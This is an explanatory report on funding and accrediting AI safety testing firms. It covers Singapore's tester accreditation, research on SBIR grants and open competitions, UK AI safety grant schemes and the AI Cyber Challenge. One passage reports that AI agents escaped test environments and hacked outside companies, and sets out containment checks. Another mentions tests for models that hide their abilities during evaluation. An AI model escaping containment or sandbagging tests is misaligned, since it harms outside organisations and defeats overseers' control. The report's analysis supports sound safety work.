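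Based on the foundation's list of case studies, the five accredited firms had tested 18 of the 30 applications in the pilot and sandbox, so the foundation had a chance to see their work before vouching for them. But it also has an interest in their success, because it is trying to build a market for AI testing in Singapore and introduces these firms to customers, so an organisation with less at stake might be a better judge.

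AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria for accreditation, which include technical skill, track record, finances and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. There is no fee, which helps small firms, but the financial check may disadvantage them, because an excellent tester that is young and has six months of cash can look financially risky to an assessor. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe or cover changes made to the system after the test.

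None of the published criteria measures how many faults a tester misses. A programme could measure this by hiding known faults in an application and counting how many each firm finds, or by having two firms test the same application separately. Suppose the first firm finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second firm found half of the first firm's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together the firms found 16, so both missed about 4. This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find. The two tests of AskMax cannot be compared this way because they looked for mostly different problems.

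A tester also has to avoid causing harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said their own AI had also hacked other organisations. Meta's and Google's incidents happened during tests run with Irregular, a security startup.

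This shows that a tester needs more than skill at finding dangerous behaviour. It does not show that Irregular was to blame, because in a joint test the developer may control the model while the tester designs the task, and either can make a mistake that lets the model reach a real company's systems. A programme that vouches for testers should also check who sets up the test environment, what the model can reach from it, who watches the test and who can stop it. The partners should agree in advance who will warn an outside company if something goes wrong.

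The criteria the foundation published before launching its accreditation scheme do not mention containment, although the check on "operational readiness" might include it. The risk of a test causing harm was small in the two Changi tests, where the partners used separate copies or secure test versions of the applications. The risk is greater with agents, because a tester has to give an agent realistic tools to find out how it misuses them, and a tool that can send a real email or change a real booking can do harm during the test. The foundation could accredit firms separately for testing agents, and require them to show that they can use simulated tools or shut off access to real ones.

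## What research grants to small firms change

Research grants are meant for companies still developing a product, unlike pairing, which helps companies that already have a test to sell. Economists have studied such grants for decades, mostly in other industries. Their best studies suggest that a small first grant can help a young firm a lot, that a larger second grant helps much less, and that firms with their own research budgets may save the money. Economists know less about whether grants change what firms work on.

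Much of the evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which the US Congress authorised in 1982. Eleven federal agencies run it. A Phase 1 grant pays for a proof of concept. Only Phase 1 winners can apply for Phase 2, which pays for more extensive development. Cohen (2026) gives the current limits as $305,000 for Phase 1 and $2 million for Phase 2, but they were lower in the years that economists have studied. The government takes no shares and does not require matching private money. Applicants must be for-profit firms that are mostly American-owned and have fewer than 500 employees, so a safety organisation that became a non-profit could not apply.

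### Firms on either side of the funding line

Regression discontinuity reduces selection bias by comparing applicants just above the funding line with applicants just below it.

In an invented example, a funder runs 100 competitions. Each has six applicants, and the top three get a grant. Two years later, the funder checks how many firms have raised venture capital:

| Place in the ranking | Grant | Share that raised venture capital |
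|---|---|---|
| 1st | Yes | 36% |
| 2nd | Yes | 33% |
| 3rd | Yes | 30% |
| 4th | No | 17% |
| 5th | No | 14% |
| 6th | No | 11% |

On average, 33% of winners and 14% of losers raised money, a gap of 19 percentage points. But the share also falls by three points with each place, among winners and losers alike, so the assessors were evidently good at spotting promising firms. The funding line is halfway between third and fourth place. The winners' trend, extended down to the line, reaches 28.5%, and the losers' trend, extended up to it, reaches 18.5%:

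effect of the grant = 28.5% − 18.5% = 10 percentage points

The other nine points of the gap are selection bias.

The method fails if officials can move a favoured applicant above the funding cutoff. At the US Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win, because a separate office decides that later.

Even when the method works, it measures the effect only on firms near the line. The grant may have made no difference to firms in first place because they were already so attractive to investors, and the calculation would still give ten points. That estimate is useful to a funder deciding whether to award a few more grants, but a finance ministry deciding whether to close the programme needs the average effect on all winners, which could be much lower or higher.

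This matters less when competitions have few winners. The Department of Energy's competitions averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. If every competition had at least one winner, nearly 60% of all winners were the lowest-ranked winner in their competition.

### A small grant with a large effect

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used regression discontinuity to study the Department of Energy's SBIR grants. A later report, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), adds US Census Bureau data on jobs, revenue and wages. It covers more than 4,500 firms that applied to the department's renewable energy and fossil fuel offices between 1995 and 2013.

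*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the study, found that a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. At that rate, the government had to award about 11 grants for one extra firm to raise venture capital. Each grant was worth up to $150,000 by the end of that period, so the total cost was up to $1.7 million. Winners also had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the grant. Their patents rose by about 250%, on a count that gives more weight to patents that later inventors cite.

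Young firms gained the most. The effect on patents was larger for firms that had few or no patents before, and it shrank by 20% with each SBIR award a firm had already won.

Wages at the firms rose by about 11%, and Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview of her research, that the firms used grants partly to pay long-serving employees. These employees seem to have accepted low pay early on in return for more later. Paying them may hold a young company together, but it means the grant funds less new research than its size suggests.

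Phase 2 grants were worth up to $1 million and had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Howell estimates that they doubled winners' citation-weighted patents. But each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants for a regression discontinuity analysis, so she compared winners with losers without adjusting for rank. If the losers were weaker firms, the estimate is too high. Even if the estimate is right, a dollar of Phase 2 money produced only about a tenth as many citation-weighted patents as a dollar of Phase 1 money.

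The second phase was disappointing partly because many of the strongest firms did not apply. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners skipped it, and firms that had raised venture capital were especially likely to do so. NBER's overview attributes this to the eligibility rules, which required firms to keep the same business strategy and barred investors from owning more than half of the company. A firm whose prototype showed that it should sell something else had to choose between changing its strategy and applying for $1 million.

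### Money or a mark of quality

Howell concludes that the grants helped firms because they paid for prototypes. She thinks the effect probably did not come from investors treating the award as a sign of quality, as they may do with admission to a financial sandbox. Firms that were short of money gained more than others, which supports her view, but investors often know little about such firms, so a sign of quality would help these firms too. The Phase 2 results are stronger evidence, because the second award had no measurable effect on venture capital, even though winning two competitions should impress investors more than winning one.

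The SME Instrument, an EU scheme, gave research grants to small firms in many countries and industries. It provided a more direct test because some firms received a mark of quality but no money. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, by Pietro Santoleri, Andrea Mina and two colleagues, studied the scheme using regression discontinuity. Grants led to more investment and more patents, but firms that received only the mark of quality did no better than they would have without it.

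This is good evidence that the money matters, but weaker evidence that certificates never work, because investors could also see that these firms had not won a grant. Investors learn nothing similarly negative from a firm's admission to a sandbox.

Studies using regression discontinuity do not always find that grants work. The European researchers began with Howell's study, which found gains, and a study of grants in northern Italy, which found none. Howell notes that the Italian grants went to large firms, which had to contribute some of their own money. Large firms can often pay for a promising project without help, so both results may be right.

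### When a firm saves its own money

Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared firms that won SBIR awards with similar firms that did not. Over a decade, the winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital. But the gains were confined to firms in regions with a lot of venture capital, and firms that won several awards did no better than firms that won one.

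*The long-term effects of R&D subsidies on firm performance* (2022), published by a Swedish government agency, warns that matching can miss hidden differences between firms, so selection bias may explain part of this. The regional pattern may exist because a grant is more useful when nearby investors can pay for the next stage, or because regions with many investors have better firms.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same programme. Firms that had more employees and did more research won more grants, so Wallsten used linked equations to separate this pattern from the effect of the grants. He found that grants did not increase employment and that they replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar.

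The two economists who disagree most, Wallsten and Howell, looked at different kinds of firm. Wallsten studied young listed companies, which could raise money by selling shares. Howell found the largest gains among young firms that had won few or no earlier grants. She also reports in her NBER overview that SBIR awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them, in both energy and defence. So whether a grant adds to research depends heavily on who gets it. That may be why Toole and two other economists, in their 1999 survey of 35 years of studies, called the findings on crowding out "ambivalent".

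The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* warns that officials who fund the most commercially promising proposals can create an "illusion of success", because firms are inclined to pay for such work themselves. This argument is strongest for established firms, since a start-up with a promising proposal may still be unable to pay for a prototype.

A grant can also get a company started and leave it dependent on more grants. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe Airak, a company that got 95% of its revenue from SBIR awards and would probably not have started without them. Its managers knew the risk of relying on grants and expected to apply for at most two more in the following year. Critics use "SBIR mills" to describe firms that repeatedly win awards but have little interest in selling what they develop.

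### Letting firms choose the topic

A funder can steer innovation by naming the problems it wants solved. For years, the US Air Force did this in great detail through its SBIR competitions. In one, it sought a durable, affordable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018, the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

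Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two approaches. (Rathje works for the Air Force.) Officials used the same process for both, scoring proposals on technology, team and commercial potential, and funded those with the highest scores. The researchers used regression discontinuity to study 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They followed the firms until January 2023:

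| Outcome after the award decision | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning on a specified topic | Effect of winning an open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| A patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| A patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 points | +7.0 points |
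| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

The open competitions achieved more than those on specified topics, with a third of the money per firm. Open awards were worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for awards on specified topics.

The falls in the third column are too uncertain to show that specified topics did harm. The rise in later SBIR awards is only weakly significant in this sample, but it also appears in a much larger sample of 21,365 proposals from 2003 to 2019. The rise there is only 3.2 percentage points, compared with the roughly 46% of applicants who won at least two more awards. So winning on a specified topic seems to help a firm win again, but the effect may be modest.

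The size of the advantage for open competitions is also uncertain. The estimated difference in the chance of winning a defence contract is 20 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 39. The study covers 328 specified topics but only six open competitions, all within about two years. Anduril, a maker of military technology, got its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. But it already had venture capital and might have entered the defence market without the $50,000 award.

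### Why open competitions did better

Open competitions attracted younger firms, and more of their applicants already had venture capital. These differences in who applied may explain why the open competitions did better. Howell and colleagues tested this possibility in three ways.

Adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology changed the estimates very little. The researchers then looked at 507 firms that had applied on specified topics before entering an open competition. Winning the open competition raised these firms' chance of getting a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. It also seemed to help them raise venture capital, but the effect was small and uncertain.

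The third test used only the specified topics. The researchers compared the text of the proposals by computer and classed a topic as broad if its applicants had proposed very different things. Winning on a broad topic raised a firm's chance of getting a patent by six or seven percentage points more than winning on a narrow one. Applicants for broad and narrow topics were otherwise much alike, which makes this the most persuasive of the tests for patents. The researchers found no clear difference for venture capital.

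The kind of firm that applies may matter more for venture capital than the researchers' conclusion implies. Among the younger half of applicants, winning an open competition raised the chance of getting venture capital by 22 percentage points more than winning one on a specified topic did. The difference was almost zero among the older half.

The researchers think open competitions work because firms know about technologies that the Air Force does not. An official who writes a detailed topic can ask only for things they already know are possible. In an open competition, a firm can suggest a military use for a product it is developing for civilian customers.

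Open winners also had the advantage of meeting a possible customer, which may explain some of the gain. Their task was to show that they could develop the product with a part of the Air Force that might buy it. Telling investors that the world's largest funder of research is interested in a product is more persuasive than showing them a finished research report. The prospect of a Phase 2 award may have helped too, since investors could expect more public money to follow.

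### What the funder gives up

With an open call, the funder gets more of what firms already want to make. That suited the Air Force, which wanted civilian technology companies to enter the defence market, but it would work less well for a funder worried about one neglected danger.

Suppose a funder can support 20 AI safety startups and cares most about preventing loss of control. An open call raises each firm's chance of producing a useful tool by 12 percentage points, but only one firm in five works on loss of control. A narrow call raises the chance by only four points, but every firm works on that problem. The open call produces 2.4 extra tools on average (20 × 0.12), about 0.5 of them for loss of control. The narrow call produces 0.8, all for loss of control, so it suits this funder better. The open call would produce more tools for loss of control only if more than a third of its firms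 worked on the problem.

All these figures are invented, and the one for the narrow call may be too favorable. The Air Force study found no benefit from specified topics, even in whether the military later bought from the firm, the outcome it cared about most. A narrow call has no advantage if it produces nothing useful on the chosen subject.

One possible compromise is the Department of Energy's approach, which names a fairly broad area, such as getting energy from underground heat, and leaves the firm to decide what to build. Howell and colleagues think this may be one reason the department's grants worked when the Air Force's specified topics did not. Another possible reason is that the energy grants reached more new firms. In 2019, about half of the energy department's winners had not won an SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter of the Department of Defense's.

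An AI safety funder could do the same by specifying the danger but not the method. It might ask for ways to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, without saying whether applicants should read the model's internal activity, retrain it or question it. That would exclude the office chatbot filter but still allow ideas the funder had not thought of.

### The price of changing subject

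A call for proposals on a chosen subject can attract people who already work on it or persuade others to switch to it. Only switching counts as additionality in direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to make scientists switch.

Myers used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which sometimes invites proposals on particular topics. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing the words in the two. If scientists skip a small grant on a distant subject but apply for a large one, their choices show how much money it takes to get them to work on that subject.

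In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million in grant money to change the subject of their work by 30%. That is much more than the NIH pays through any of its common types of grant. Because the $4 million is an expected value, a scientist with a one in five chance of winning would need a grant worth $20 million.

An earlier version of the study measured the change differently and found that a fairly small shift required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

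Changing subject is expensive for scientists, partly because their knowledge, equipment and reputation are worth less in a new field. Yet changes of about 30% are common in the data, even though few grants come close to covering their cost. Some scientists presumably wanted to move anyway. A funder can attract them with a small grant, but they are also the most likely to have moved without it.

Myers found that narrow calls seem to attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than offset their extra cost. But if those scientists would have done equally good work on something else, part of what the funder gains is work that another field would have had.

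The American Economic Association, which published the study, stresses that scientists are much more likely to respond to a call for proposals that is close to their current work. A funder that asks for tests of loss of control should therefore expect most applications to come from people who already build such tests. Its annual report could list ten new projects on the subject even if no researcher had switched topics.

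### Which results apply to AI safety startups

The energy result would carry over to AI safety startups only if the startup were short of money, a prototype could settle investors' main doubt, and investors were ready to fund the next stage. A company building a tamper-proof box for AI servers comes close to meeting these conditions. Investors cannot easily judge the design on paper, and testing a working box would show whether it detects an attack.

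The result clearly does not apply to a company that sells security software to businesses and has several investors competing to fund it. It is harder to tell whether it applies to a company building a free, public test for dangerous behaviour. That company may badly need money, but a prototype cannot show investors that anyone will pay for the test. A grant could still get the test built. The funder should then judge the grant by whether developers use the test, since the company may never raise venture capital.

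The energy grants may also be too small to be a model for funding AI safety startups. If an AI engineer costs $300,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), a $150,000 grant would cover six months of one engineer's time and leave nothing for computing power.

Few AI safety startups are publicly traded, as the firms in Wallsten's study were, but some have just as much access to money. A grant to Alice, the red-teaming company, would probably replace money it already had. Based on Lerner's result, grants would help startups more in places with many investors, such as San Francisco and London, if those investors are willing to fund safety work.

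The Air Force result depends on the funder also being a very large customer. The Department of Defense pays for about 60% of the US government's research and development and also buys the products. Most AI safety funders don't buy products, so winning a charity's open call does not bring a startup closer to a major contract. A government that planned to use the winning tools in its own tests of AI systems would be a closer match to the Air Force.

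The benefits of open competitions do not seem to depend on firms making weapons. When Howell and colleagues left out firms known to be in aerospace and defence, the advantage that open competitions gave firms in winning defence contracts rose from nine points to 16. But the remaining firms could sell to the military and often to civilian customers as well, whereas a company that tests for loss of control may have only a few AI laboratories to sell to.

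Patents are a poor measure of success in AI safety, where a method does the most good if everyone can copy it. NBER's overview describes a study of 22 American universities in which patents alone would have suggested that federal funding cuts improved research. Researchers who lost federal funding published less and were about half as likely to start a technology company, but they were twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. According to the study, this was partly because private funders took over some of the work and claimed rights to the results.

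The Air Force had reason to worry about firms that kept winning awards and never sold it anything, but repeated grants can be justified when the product is a public good. A small company that maintains a free set of safety tests may need grants every year because it has nothing to sell. Whether those grants are wasted depends on whether developers and regulators run the tests, which a funder can check before renewing them.

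Myers's $4 million figure does not apply to startups. They may need less money to change subject, because an engineer who builds filters for chatbots already has many of the skills needed to test for loss of control, and a young company has less of a reputation to lose. But the company may have promised its investors a different product, and it may have to turn away paying customers to switch. A funder could find out more by asking applicants how much they would need to work on each of several subjects, though applicants would have a reason to exaggerate.

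The rule that kept strong energy firms out of Phase 2 would probably do even more harm in AI safety, where a test can become useless within months if it is too easy for new models or they learn to recognise it. A funder that wants work on a particular danger can require the company to keep working on that danger while letting it change the product.

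## Public competitions for AI safety and security work

Several of Britain's public grants for AI safety were designed for researchers and non-profits, so they provide little evidence yet on whether grants help AI safety startups the way the American energy grants helped young energy firms. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition that ended in 2025, paid companies, and far more is known about its results.

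### Who can apply for a grant

Three of the schemes below belong wholly or partly to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public funder of risky research. Although the AI Safety Fund is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, it is included for comparison with schemes outside Britain.

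| Scheme | Budget | Size of each award | Open to companies? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | No | No winners on AISI's grants page in May 2026 |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m | Up to £200,000 | Unclear | 20 projects chosen |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m awarded | £50,000 to £1m | Apparently | Over 60 projects chosen |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m | Unclear | Probably | No awards listed by late July 2026 |
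| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, cyber security call | Part of £59m | £2.5m to £3.5m | Yes | No winners named by December 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m in one round | About $450,000 on average | Unclear | 11 projects chosen |

The UK government launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025 for researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, according to its press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund's web page listed no winners, but that may only be because nobody had updated it, as it was still advertising a webinar from June 2025.

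AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced the 20 systemic safety grants, which fund research on protecting systems such as financial markets and energy grids from AI failures. Each grant is worth up to £200,000, so together they account for at most £4 million of the £8.5 million programme reported in BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024).

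The Alignment Project instead grew from an initial £15 million, reported in Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, to more than £27 million in awards. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the funders, alongside British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. So a public competition can attract private money, though some of these companies might have paid for similar research anyway. The project also offers private investment for commercial work on alignment, which suggests that companies can take part. AISI has closed applications and did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

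The AI Assurance Innovation Fund matters most to startups that sell testing. It is meant to pay for research, pilots and prototypes in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, but the OECD listed no awards ten months after the fund was announced.

ARIA's cyber security call has the largest awards in the table and is open to startups if more than half of the work takes place in the UK, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams build software and computer-checked mathematical proofs that the software has certain security properties, and a separate red team then attacks it. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and judges applicants partly on whether they could get the software widely used.

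The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on specific subjects, including biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the California Institute of Technology. The Challenge Fund has four priorities but accepts other ideas. Applicants send a short expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then work on a full proposal with a research sponsor from AISI.

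Payment rules can exclude small organisations that are formally eligible. AISI's *Grants* page says Challenge Fund winners are paid monthly in arrears, but its listing on the government's grants website says payment normally comes at the end of the project, once AISI has approved a final report. A small charity would have to cover about a month of costs under the first arrangement, but might have to cover the full £200,000 under the second.

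### Judging what would happen anyway

The Challenge Fund gives priority to work that "would not be realised without this support". Assessors therefore have to judge additionality from a written proposal, before anyone has done the work.

A university researcher can easily meet the condition, because a professor who needs a grant to hire an assistant cannot do the project without the grant. But the professor might have got the money elsewhere, or another laboratory might have published the same result six months later. An assessor therefore has to know what the rest of the field is doing as well as what the applicant can afford.

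*AI Champions* is a 2026 call from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, for small and medium-sized companies developing new AI. Innovate UK asks applicants what the project would look like without public funding, which other sources of money they have tried and why those were unsuitable. Applicants have 400 words to answer, and three assessors score the answer. However, in the same question Innovate UK also invites them to explain how a grant would attract investors or get a product to market sooner, so a company that would go ahead without the grant, only more slowly, can still write an excellent answer.

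The Sovereign AI Fund, another government scheme, offers £1 million to £9 million for shared datasets and automated laboratories through its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which includes AI assurance among its subject areas. The programme normally pays no more than half the cost of a commercial project, but it will consider 70% if, among other conditions, the project would not proceed at a lower rate. Private backers must pay the rest. A company that could manage with 50% has a reason to say it needs 70%, so the rule works best if officials are prepared to offer 50% and accept that the company may decline.

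Even a mediocre assessor can help. Suppose 100 good proposals reach the Challenge Fund, and 60 of them really need the money. All 100 applicants say they do. If assessors judge each case correctly 70% of the time, they will approve 42 of the 60 and, by mistake, 12 of the other 40. About 78% of the approved projects need the money, compared with 60% if the assessors had ignored the question. The fund can afford 25 grants of the maximum size, so it would support about 19 projects that needed it instead of 15. The price of those four is that 18 deserving applicants are turned away. (The figures for need and accuracy are invented.)

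ARIA applied the test to a technology and cancelled a competition as a result. Its Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to build AI systems whose safety could be proved mathematically. The largest planned award was £18 million, for a non-profit that would develop the machine learning, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals.

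In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default", and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the teams. ARIA put its effort into tools for mathematical assurance, and later shifted the programme towards applications such as cyber security. Startups can enter the competition that replaced the original, which only a non-profit could have won.

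This is a better use of the criterion than a box on an application form, because the funder relied on evidence that applicants had no part in writing. Withdrawing £18 million that ARIA had already advertised also took some courage. ARIA could justify the withdrawal by its rule that a programme must aim at something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", which Ammann repeats in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan.

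A weakness of the decision is that a commercial laboratory may achieve the technical goal without the safeguard ARIA had wanted, which was for a non-profit with strong governance and security to control the technology. Whether the £18 million would have made a difference depends on how much one thinks the type of owner matters.

### What applying costs

Innovate UK's AI Champions call is for more capable AI rather than safety, but its terms show that entrants to a popular competition can put work into applications with little chance of winning. Innovate UK warned companies considering the call that they "could have 2% chance of success", based on similar competitions. It also won't fund projects that produce no defensible intellectual property, which would exclude a company building a free public safety test.

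At 2%, there are 50 applications for every award. If each takes ten working days, applicants spend:

50 applications × 10 days = 500 working days per award

Ten days is an assumption, but a plausible one, because the form allows about 6,500 words of answers and companies must attach a project plan and a list of risks.

A project can cost £150,000 to £250,000, and Innovate UK pays up to 70% for a small company, so the largest grant is £175,000. Divided by 500 days of application work, that is £350 a day. An engineer on £80,000 a year costs about £360 for each working day, before employer's taxes and rent. Applicants as a group could therefore spend more on applying than the winners receive. For the smallest projects, with a grant of £105,000, the break-even point is £210 a day.

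A 2% chance of winning £175,000 is worth £3,500 to a company, and a winner must pay at least 30% of the project's cost. The £3 million budget would cover about 17 of the largest grants. At a 2% success rate, that implies about 860 applicants. At ten days each, they would spend about 8,600 days in total, or 39 years of full-time work for one person.

Founders can reuse some of this work, such as a technical plan or a list of risks, with investors. The 2% figure was also a warning given in advance, and the true rate may have been higher. Still, a funder that counts only the value of its grants leaves out the work of applying, most of which is done by companies it did not fund.

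Companies need a higher chance of winning to justify applying for a smaller grant. In *Frontier AI Discovery*, a related call from Innovate UK Business Connect, first-stage projects can cost at most £50,000, so the largest grant is £35,000. If an application took ten days at £360 a day, a company would need a more than 10% chance of winning for the expected grant to exceed the cost of applying.

The Challenge Fund's two-stage process takes applicants less time. If 50 applicants each spend one day on an expression of interest, and the five shortlisted each spend nine more days on a full proposal, the total is 95 days per award (50 + 45), instead of 500 if all 50 wrote full proposals. Assessors will reject some good ideas that need more than a page or two to explain, but with a 2% success rate they would reject good ideas under either design.

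### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The challenge concerned AI-driven cyber defence, so its results are more directly relevant to firms like AISLE than to those that test AI models.

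The money came in four stages:

1. In March 2024, DARPA (2024) awarded $1 million each to seven small companies.
2. In August 2024, 42 teams competed in a semifinal, and the best seven won $2 million each, as DARPA (2024) announced.
3. In August 2025, the top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.
4. Until March 2026, the seven finalists could earn up to $200,000 each for finding and fixing flaws in important software already in use.

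DARPA first planned to fund small companies through SBIR but replaced this with the $1 million prizes (DARPA, 2023). The prizes still worked like grants, because companies qualified with a technical paper and received the award before the months set aside for building their systems. About 71% of the $29.5 million in the first three stages was awarded before the final, which makes the contest closer to a series of milestone payments than to a pure prize.

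The final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a repair, with fewer points for late answers and a penalty for wrong ones (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team had $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of language model credits.

| Team | Final score | $1m small-business award | Prize money by the end of the final |
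|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | No | $6m |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Yes | $6m |
| Theori | 210.7 | No | $3.5m |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | No | $2m |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Yes | $3m |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Yes | $3m |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Yes | $3m |

Four of the seven small-business winners named on the AIxCC website reached the final. If all seven entered the semifinal, their success rate was 57%, compared with 9% (three of 35) for everyone else. DARPA had picked these companies for their technical plans, so they were probably stronger to begin with, and the $1 million award may not explain the difference. The overall winner did not receive the award, but it had support from Georgia Tech and Samsung Research.

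Penalties for wrong answers decided second place. Theori led Trail of Bits by about seven points before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points to them while Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Theori fell behind and missed out on $1.5 million in prize money. False alarms are also a problem for companies that sell security tools, so penalizing wrong answers in a contest seems sensible.

Reliability mattered even more. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept going. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 inputs for one flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same software with an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program altered inputs until it fails. Under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They conclude that a system that only applied basic methods reliably would have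 finished in the top three.

So the prize rewarded good engineering at least as much as new ideas. There were new ideas too, since the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, apparently because language models could work out what the code was doing. (The researchers include contestants and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to confirm the contest's findings, but their account is not especially flattering to the contestants.)

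Losing teams bore much of the cost. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of the 35 teams eliminated in the semifinal had five people working from March to July 2024, their 73 person-years of work would have cost $14.6 million at $200,000 a year. That is slightly more than DARPA paid the seven teams that advanced.

### What a flaw cost to find

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The agency compares this cost with bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

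The comparison makes the contest look better than it should. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost per success, and a proof, a repair and a report on the same flaw can each count as a success. Teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which at $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes, but the published scores allow at most about 850 submissions that earned points. DARPA may have counted repeats, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 inputs for one flaw. With 850 successes, the cost would be at least $420 each.

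A buyer would care more about the cost of each separate flaw. Teams found 54 planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 18 real ones, which comes to about $5,000 each. This figure is inflated because seven teams paid to search the same code, but leaving out two years of engineers' pay makes it far too low.

Some of the 43 repairs may be faulty. When Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding tools the planted flaws to fix, human reviewers found that 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's were wrong despite passing every automatic test. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that a separate review of 630 AI-written patches found the same fault in 20% to 40% of them. A contest that scores patches automatically will probably pay for some that a programmer would reject.

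### Who has used the tools

Teams had to release their systems as open source to accept prize money or compete in the final (Openwall, 2024), and DARPA confirms that all seven did. This is a large advantage over grants that let companies keep their work private. But many systems relied on computers and software DARPA had set up for the contest, according to Diecks, so outsiders found them hard to reuse. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts FuzzingBrain and a framework that lets such systems run elsewhere. A funder could prevent some of these problems by withholding part of a prize until an outsider has got the tool to work.

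Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that reviewers reproduced 27 real issues after the final, more than DARPA first announced. Some had already been fixed, and others were not security problems under the software maintainers' own standards. For example, Apache POI reads office documents, and its maintainers warn users to expect errors of the kind the teams reported.

Results improved when DARPA paid for work on software in use. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million available, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw. FuzzingBrain claims in *Impact at a Glance* to have found 62 flaws since the final, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta reports finding 25, of which nine have been fixed. Some of these may be among the 83.

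Most of this use is by the teams themselves. Theori sells its system, Xint, to businesses, but has signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander blames slow-moving industries and red tape. Trail of Bits is working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, and has fixed many. It built an entirely new system for that job because the devices' code came in a form that contest entries did not have to handle. The prize may have been more useful for training the team than for producing a tool.

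Trail of Bits has also decided against selling its contest system because selling it would fundamentally change the company. Theori is more promising as evidence that the contest led to work that would not have happened otherwise, though it was already a security company and might have built something similar anyway.

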